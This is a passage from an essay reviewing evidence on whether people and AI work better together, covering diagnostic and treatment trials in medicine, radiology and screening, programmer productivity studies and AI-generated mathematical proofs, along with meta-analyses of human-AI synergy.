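In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and counted how often the right diagnosis was among their top three. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a similar measure for doctors who questioned a simulated patient instead of reading a finished summary.

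| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors with GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US doctors with GPT-4, AI answers second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| US doctors with GPT-4, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Kidney cases with GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Simulated consultations | 65% | 75% | No clear difference from doctors with AI |

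The measures differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row. In their summary, Everett and colleagues also give 90% for the AI alone. Goh found that access to AI made no clear difference, but the later trials found that it helped, which supports Friedman's theorem. None of the later trials shows synergy. In Everett's trial and the simulated consultations, the doctors with AI roughly matched the AI alone, and in the other two they scored well below it.

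In the kidney trial, participants were good at resisting bad advice from GPT-5, but they rejected or overlooked about half of its good advice. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. When GPT-5 made a wrong suggestion, only 1 of 69 answers that had been right became wrong.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such research, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had trained in using AI.

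### Treatment plans and unused suggestions

Choosing a treatment is less clear-cut than naming a disease. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American doctors chose treatments, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, although a doctor's experience might be expected to count for more in treatment than in diagnosis. Doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands also did better with a language model, according to *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*.

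In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 cases, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendations. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On a larger set of cases generated in the same way, the weakest Google Gemini model in the study scored 71.6% without search or a doctor's help, so the doctors probably did not improve on the AI. But an AI graded the plans, using checklists that penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests. More than half of the cases also belonged in a hospital or a specialist's clinic rather than in primary care.

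The best evidence that doctors still have something to add comes from a trial added in 2026 to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 101 generalist doctors answered questions adapted from ones that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. With GPT-5.4, the doctors did better than with conventional resources but worse than the leading models alone. Many left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and GPT-5.4 actually did.

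The doctors' plans therefore complemented GPT-5.4's by including useful steps it had missed, but the doctors lost this benefit when they chose what to keep. The scoring favours keeping everything, though, because most of the severe errors in the study were omissions. It penalised harmful suggestions but did not include the cost of extra tests and referrals.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did achieve synergy by taking that choice away from the doctors. Doctors and five language models diagnosed the same written cases separately, and a program then combined their ranked lists. The combined lists were more accurate than lists from doctors alone or models alone, because doctors and models made different errors. Sawyer had recommended something close to this in 1966.

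It is unclear how long that advantage will last, since the models were weaker than today's. Another model can also provide a second opinion with different errors. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies beat teams in which one company's models checked their own work.

### Two trials with real patients

A better care plan may not improve a patient's health. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model that checks clinicians' notes during visits and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits there, and independent doctors who rated them found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the tool.

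Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested an almost identical tool in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training. Those with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect of between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

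Clinicians again made limited use of the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The clinical officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' decisions justified in only 28% of cases. The trial did not include patients treated on the AI's advice alone, so it can't show whether following every warning would have worked better.

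*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Nigeria in which health workers drafted a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. Doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement.

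This disagreement is a problem for nearly all the trials that used written cases, because a plan can read better without suiting the patient better. Like Meehl's family doctor, the doctors at the clinics had access to facts that no one had written down. The study covered only two clinics, but it suggests that scores on written cases exaggerate both how much AI adds to a doctor's work and how well it would do on its own.

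### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

The best-known forecast about radiology left out most of the radiologist's job. In November 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He considered it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

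Both deadlines have passed, and there are more radiologists than before. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research group, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023. It projected about 47,000 by 2055, even if the number of training places stays the same. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Radiology is also one of the best-paid careers in medicine.

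Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He was partly right about that. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment on chest X-rays with 227 radiologists, in which an AI program was better than 78% of them at telling patients with a condition from those without it.

The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, including the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, designed those experiments to test whether radiologists benefit from seeing the program's estimates, and found that on average they did not. Seeing the estimates improved readings when the program gave a confident estimate and the radiologist was unsure, but worsened them when the program's estimate was uncertain. Radiologists gave the estimates too little weight relative to their own judgment, and treated the two as independent although both came largely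 from the same image.

Radiologists did improve when they could see the patient's history, which the AI lacked. As in the broken-leg case, they had useful extra information, but they lacked the skill to combine it with the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to both.

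### The Swedish mammography trial

In the MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, Swedish researchers tested a way of dividing the work of breast screening between radiologists and an AI program. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the program first rated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the program. The figures below are from Sánchez's review.

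| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in reading workload | – | 44% lower |

This is much stronger evidence than the trials of written cases, because the women were real patients and the researchers followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, but it makes it unlikely that the lighter workload led to more of them. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections will save lives, since some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

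The MASAI trial supports using fewer radiologists in partnership with a program. The program took over much of the second radiologist's work, and the results improved. The trial had no group that only the program screened, so it does not show whether the remaining radiologist still improved the results.

Machines already do one kind of screening alone. In 2018 American regulators authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a specialist reading them. In a trial of 900 people, the program correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it.

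### Why radiologists kept their jobs

A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised scans, taught, and carried out procedures such as biopsies. If the 44% reduction seen in MASAI applied to all image reading, AI would save about 16% of a radiologist's time (0.44 × 0.36). Growth of 3% a year in demand for radiologists' work would absorb that saving in about six years. The saving would probably be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

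Demand for radiologists' work has grown because populations are ageing and doctors order more scans as scanning gets faster and easier. Hinton's forecast assumed that radiologists and machines would compete for a fixed amount of work.

Law and payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. American regulations require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and Medicare's fee for reading a scan goes to a doctor. A radiologist who signs a report can be sued over a missed tumour. If nobody signs, the hospital or the software company must accept that risk. A hospital that must still pay a radiologist to read scans therefore saves little money by using a program, even one that reads them better.

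These reasons have different implications for how long the job will last. Biopsies and conversations with surgeons require abilities that an image-reading program doesn't have. Liability and payment rules would keep a radiologist in place even if the radiologist made the readings worse, but legislators could change those rules at any time.

### A disputed sign of lost skill

Doctors who check a machine need to keep the skill that it replaces, as Bainbridge argued about operators. The most discussed medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, these programs raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to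 29.1% in the other.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres started using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. With about 1,400 patients, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

The drop in the detection rate may still have causes other than lost skill. Margondai and colleagues list the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors had become worse at spotting them.

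The pilots in Casner's study kept most of their manual skill despite years of automation, so a large loss of skill in doctors within a few months would be surprising. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then compare how well they perform without it. Even if the loss is real, it harms patients only when the AI is unavailable or when doctors have to notice what it missed. The gains in the two randomised trials were larger than the six-point drop in Poland.

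### Utah's pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Doctors review less of the AI's work as the pilot proceeds, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then check only a weekly sample.

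Schwartz, Miller and Masarie, and Friedman did not say when the doctor could step back. Utah has set a threshold based on the number of patients, though only for a low-risk condition and a short list of topical treatments. Doctors who review decisions only afterwards cannot stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but they can still notice a pattern of errors and have it fixed.

The first stages are too short to reveal rare harms. By the usual 95% standard, if doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The first 100 patients could reveal more about the doctors. If the company records every prescription that a doctor changes, and other specialists judge each change, Utah will know whether the doctors were correcting the AI's errors or overriding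 its good decisions.

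## Programming and mathematics: who supplies the ideas

A programmer can often find out in seconds whether an AI's code is wrong by running it, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof line by line. A doctor who reviews an AI's prescriptions may wait weeks to learn whether one was wrong. Companies also use checks like those in programming and mathematics to train AI, letting it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers, which is probably the main reason AI has advanced fastest in these two fields. Licklider gave people the questions, the hypotheses and the judgement of results, and gave machines the routine work. Programming and mathematics are where that division is most likely to be breaking down.

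### Amodei's "centaur phase"

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a *New York Times* podcast that software was in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief". The episode was titled "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?" (New Savanna, *Claude's constitution and other matters AI*, 2026). Amodei said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an engine's chess moves could beat a person or an engine playing alone, but that engines alone have since overtaken such pairs. He expected the same to happen in software engineering (Slashdot, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*).

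Amodei claimed synergy. Like Licklider, he also forecast that the partnership would be temporary, but he expected it to last a much shorter time. His dates for chess are about right.

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he thought AI would be able to do coding from end to end in "one or two years", or roughly between early 2027 and early 2028. He was a little less sure about work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If the centaur phase in programming began with the first popular coding assistants in 2021 and ends on his schedule, it will have lasted six or seven years, compared with nine to 16 in chess.

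It is too early to judge that forecast, but the deadline for an earlier one has passed. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. The company's published figures are a little lower. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January 2026 that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% in May. Amodei was therefore right about the direction, but AI's share of code has probably grown more slowly than he predicted, except on some teams.

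Patel objected that the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of who supplies the ideas. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write every line a computer runs, and nobody credits them with the ideas. Amodei agreed and described a series of milestones: AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and writing memos, then all of today's tasks. He thought engineers could move to higher-level work even then, but at a later stage he expected demand for them to fall by 90%.

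### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether AI makes programmers faster. The researchers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

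Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

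The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The tools are obsolete, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and an assistant can add little for people who know a project that well. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up developers in exactly the same setting. The developers' false impression that they had worked faster remains more relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's impressions.

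The trial also tested only for augmentation, because it never gave the same tasks to the AI alone. An AI-only test would have been of little use in early 2025, when models could rarely finish such work unaided. By 2026, checking Amodei's claim that programmers and AI form centaurs required that comparison.

### A control group that wanted its AI back

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

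| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

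For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. AI would save 35% overall, but if the developer submits only the first six tasks, the experiment will measure only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, and switched to other work while they waited, could not say how long any one task had taken.

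The refusals are some evidence that AI now helps a great deal, since people were giving up paid work on projects of their own choosing. But they are not proof, because the developers of early 2025 believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and working with AI may simply be more pleasant.

In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their output between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to questions about the value of the work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because AI also speeds up work that matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier false impressions, reported the smallest gains of any group. About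 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

### How much of the work AI does

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic has published the widest range of measures, and they give very different impressions of how much AI adds.

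| Measure at Anthropic | Date in 2026 | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | May | Over 80% | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter | 8 times | Company records |
| Researchers' output, compared with having no AI | March | About 4 times | Median guess of 130 employees |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August | 26% | Claude's own assessment |
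| Speed of the company's AI research | August | Less than doubled | Company's risk report |

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. It says the fourfold figure is probably somewhat high too. The last row comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that the company's research was significantly faster with AI, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

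The large and small figures can both be true. Suppose AI had reduced the time for some part of the research to zero. If the whole is still less than twice as fast, that part must originally have taken less than half of the time. The rest would include deciding what to try, checking the results and waiting for experiments to run.

The most relevant figure for Licklider's division is the 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development that Claude leads, because it measures work rather than lines of code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the figure in September, and IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, and Claude then judged how far AI had automated each. Claude "leads" a task if it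 does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure had been under 1% in February. No category was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

Having a company's AI assess its own share of the work is an obvious weakness. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

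### What engineers still do

Licklider observed in 1960 that people gave one another goals but had to specify every step to a computer. Anthropic reports that its engineers now supply the goal and Claude works out the method. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some pasted text. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days.

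AI systems are also starting to supply hypotheses, a job Licklider assigned to people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, which was how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents made less progress on the underlying problem than on the test.

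Machines had formed hypotheses before, in narrower fields. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot King's team built in the 2000s, which proposed functions for particular yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to decide between them. Adam's designers gave it the biological background and the form its hypotheses could take, while the Claude agents needed much less of this.

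People may keep an advantage in what Anthropic calls "research taste", which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company tried to measure part of this by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because every example was a human mistake, the results can't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, but they do show that the models are improving quickly at this task.

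Engineers also review the code that AI writes, and many companies now produce it faster than people can read it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. AI agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose less. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work too if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

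A bottleneck at review shows that the company requires review, but it doesn't show how much review improves the code. More comments could mean that reviewers are catching more mistakes, or that they are asking for changes that don't matter. Telling these apart would require counting the bugs reviewers remove and the good changes they delay or spoil, as Campagner's team did for diagnoses. Machines are also taking over part of the reviewing. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, in code that human engineers had written and approved.

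People also have less to correct. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude succeeded without correction rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, again by Claude's own judgement. The share in which a person might have had something to fix therefore fell by about two-thirds, though the mix of tasks may have changed. The programmer and AI may still do better together than the AI alone, as Amodei assumed, but no trial has tested this.

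At OpenAI, people also keep the main decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's systems can now do the work of a "research intern", completing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. Machines might come to judge ideas better than people do, but release decisions are partly a matter of authority, which the company can reserve for people however good the machines become.

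### Demand for engineers

Forecasts about engineers' jobs differ widely even inside Anthropic. Amodei expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% at some point. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, told Platformer that there would be "100 times more engineers than there are today", if "engineer" covers everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. Both could be right on that definition, since a shopkeeper who has an agent write a stock-keeping program would count as an engineer and would not need to hire a professional one.

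In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of software developers and testers to grow by about 15% between 2024 and 2034, though such projections can change quickly, as the bureau's figures for translators did. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better. AI is unlikely to explain all of the fall, because interest rates rose sharply just before that period and technology companies had over-hired during the pandemic.

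### Four colours and 1,200 hours

Forecasts that machines would have their own mathematical ideas were decades too early. In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But the first good candidate for a new theorem came in 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s, and the result's importance is debatable.

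In between, the division of labour was much closer to Licklider's, with people supplying the ideas and computers working through the cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reasoned that if any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They then found a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer spent about 1,200 hours confirming that none of the arrangements could appear in it, so no map needs five colours.

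Nobody could check those cases by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy about it. *Proof assistants* later resolved part of the complaint. A person writes a proof in a formal language, and a small, thoroughly tested program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. Georges Gonthier completed a checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. In 1998, Thomas Hales had announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Its referees exhausted themselves checking it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his team finished a formal version in 2014. Here the person did the creative work and the machine checked it, the arrangement Fitts's group had recommended for air traffic control.

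### Tao's co-author

Formal proofs took a great deal of labour, and several mathematicians hoped AI would do it. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, made the best-known forecasts. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations*, he expected that the AI of 2026, used properly, "will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". In a *Scientific American* interview the next year, he predicted that AI would be a useful "co-pilot" within about three years. A mathematician who believed one step of a proof but couldn't see how to prove it would ask the AI to try. He also imagined mathematicians explaining a proof to an AI, which would translate it into a formal language as they talked.

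Tao's date was very accurate, and few forecasts in this field have done as well. But he underestimated how much of the work AI would do. A co-pilot fills in a step of someone else's argument, and by late 2026 AI was producing the arguments. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the organisers already know the answers. Sixteen months later, AI was answering questions that nobody had been able to answer.

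### Two results from one week

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs establish that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers as the grid grows, although a polynomial number is enough for the determinant. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus, so for a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* it is *ad* + *bc* instead of *ad* − *bc*.

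The question had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both companies also released versions of their proofs for the proof assistant Lean.

On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. Their algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links roughly doubles the work. According to Aaronson, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as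 verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

This almost reverses Licklider's division of labor. The machine supplied the hypothesis and the route to it. People still evaluated the results, a job Licklider had given them, and they also made the result clear to others, which he had not dwelt on.

### Choosing, checking and explaining

People had chosen both problems decades earlier. That choice was a real contribution, but the AI companies and the three authors inherited it, since anyone in the field could have named either problem as worth solving. These results are therefore almost no evidence of whether AI can choose good problems itself. King still lists "the identification of questions that are important rather than merely tractable" among the strengths of human scientists, but he gives no measurement. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM invented mathematical concepts and conjectures,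 rediscovered some famous ones about prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting ideas. Mathematicians could test whether current models would also run out by seeing which of the models' questions other people take up.

Machines already do much of the checking. Unlike a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis, a proof assistant such as Lean catches practically every gap in a formal proof and introduces no errors. A person who rereads a proof that Lean has accepted is therefore unlikely to improve on it. The person's remaining job is to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose the definitions behind a proof of VP ≠ VNP accidentally forbade a calculation from using any intermediate result more than once. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be weaker. Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof, though it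 requires someone who knows the subject. Another AI could help with this.

The case for people is stronger in explanation, as the spanning-tree result shows. The new algorithm will not save anyone cable, and earlier algorithms were already fast. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published one whose running time is linear except for a factor that grows so slowly that it would stay below five for any network anyone could build. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published one that they proved was as fast, up to a constant factor, as any method based on comparing costs could be, but they could not say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs was already linear in 2002, though nobody knew it. Nearly all the value of such a result is in the understanding it gives, so simplifying and clarifying it may be a large share of the useful work.

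But nobody has compared the three authors' version with an explanation by the AI. They may have made the argument much clearer than the model could have, or the model may have been able to produce the same explanation if asked once more. Their account therefore doesn't establish whether the human work was necessary.

### Who gets the credit

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Mathematicians and companies disagree about how to sign these papers. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its papers, and OpenAI signs its papers as a company. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

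An author's name on a paper has always identified both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. With the spanning-tree paper, the AI had the main ideas, while the three people vouch for the result. Reserving authorship for humans is sensible if the purpose is to identify someone who will answer for the paper. But it would make the published record useless as evidence of who supplied the ideas, unless authors describe the AI's part as frankly as these three did.

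### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, two months before these results, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

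Mathematicians had this goal before machines became better at the old one, though a sceptic might suspect otherwise. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding. He thought the unease over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and 1,200 hours of checking cases by computer had not explained it.

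Thurston also described how solving problems quickly can damage a field. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Outsiders had heard that he was "cleaning it out", and his papers were too hard for newcomers to learn from. In his next field he deliberately spent more time explaining and building shared background, and that field flourished. The medallists' worry is therefore reasonable, because a company that releases a proof and moves on to the next famous problem could drive mathematicians away from many fields at once, as Thurston did with foliations.

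But the declaration doesn't show that people are needed to find proofs, and the medallists more or less concede that they may not be. By their standard, people are indispensable because human understanding has to happen in a human, an idea on which Engelbart had also built his system. This makes the mathematician necessary as the one who benefits, like a student in a lesson, but doesn't show whether the mathematician contributes.

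So the declaration restates an old aim, and it supports a human contribution only if people explain mathematics better than AI does. To test whether they do, two groups of graduate students could study the same AI-written proof, one using the AI's explanation and the other a mathematician's, and then try to apply the proof's main idea to a new problem. If the first group did as well as the second, mathematicians would still have every reason to learn mathematics, but their colleagues would no longer need them to explain it.

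## Today's arguments that people will stay useful partners

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on hundreds of tasks, though nobody has tested a mathematician's explanation of a proof against an AI's. The pooled results show how well partnerships have worked on average, but not how long they will last. Anyone who believes in durable complementarity, meaning that people stay useful partners as machines improve, also needs an argument about the future. Economists have made most of these arguments. If correct, some would mean that people will keep improving the results, while others would mean only that people will stay employed or in charge.

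### Hundreds of experiments on one scale

One experiment counts correct diagnoses and another times programmers, so researchers can't average the scores directly. They first convert them to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary within the groups), with a slight correction for small samples. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average person using AI would beat about 69% of people working without it. By convention 0.5 is a medium-sized effect, but the practical gain can be tiny if everyone scores almost the same.

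In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI.

| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
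| Results that included the AI alone | 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

Both times, pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. The two sets of papers hardly overlap, so the second result is close to an independent confirmation of the first. The synergy figure is lower in 2026, but only by about one standard error, so the difference isn't evidence that partnerships are getting worse.

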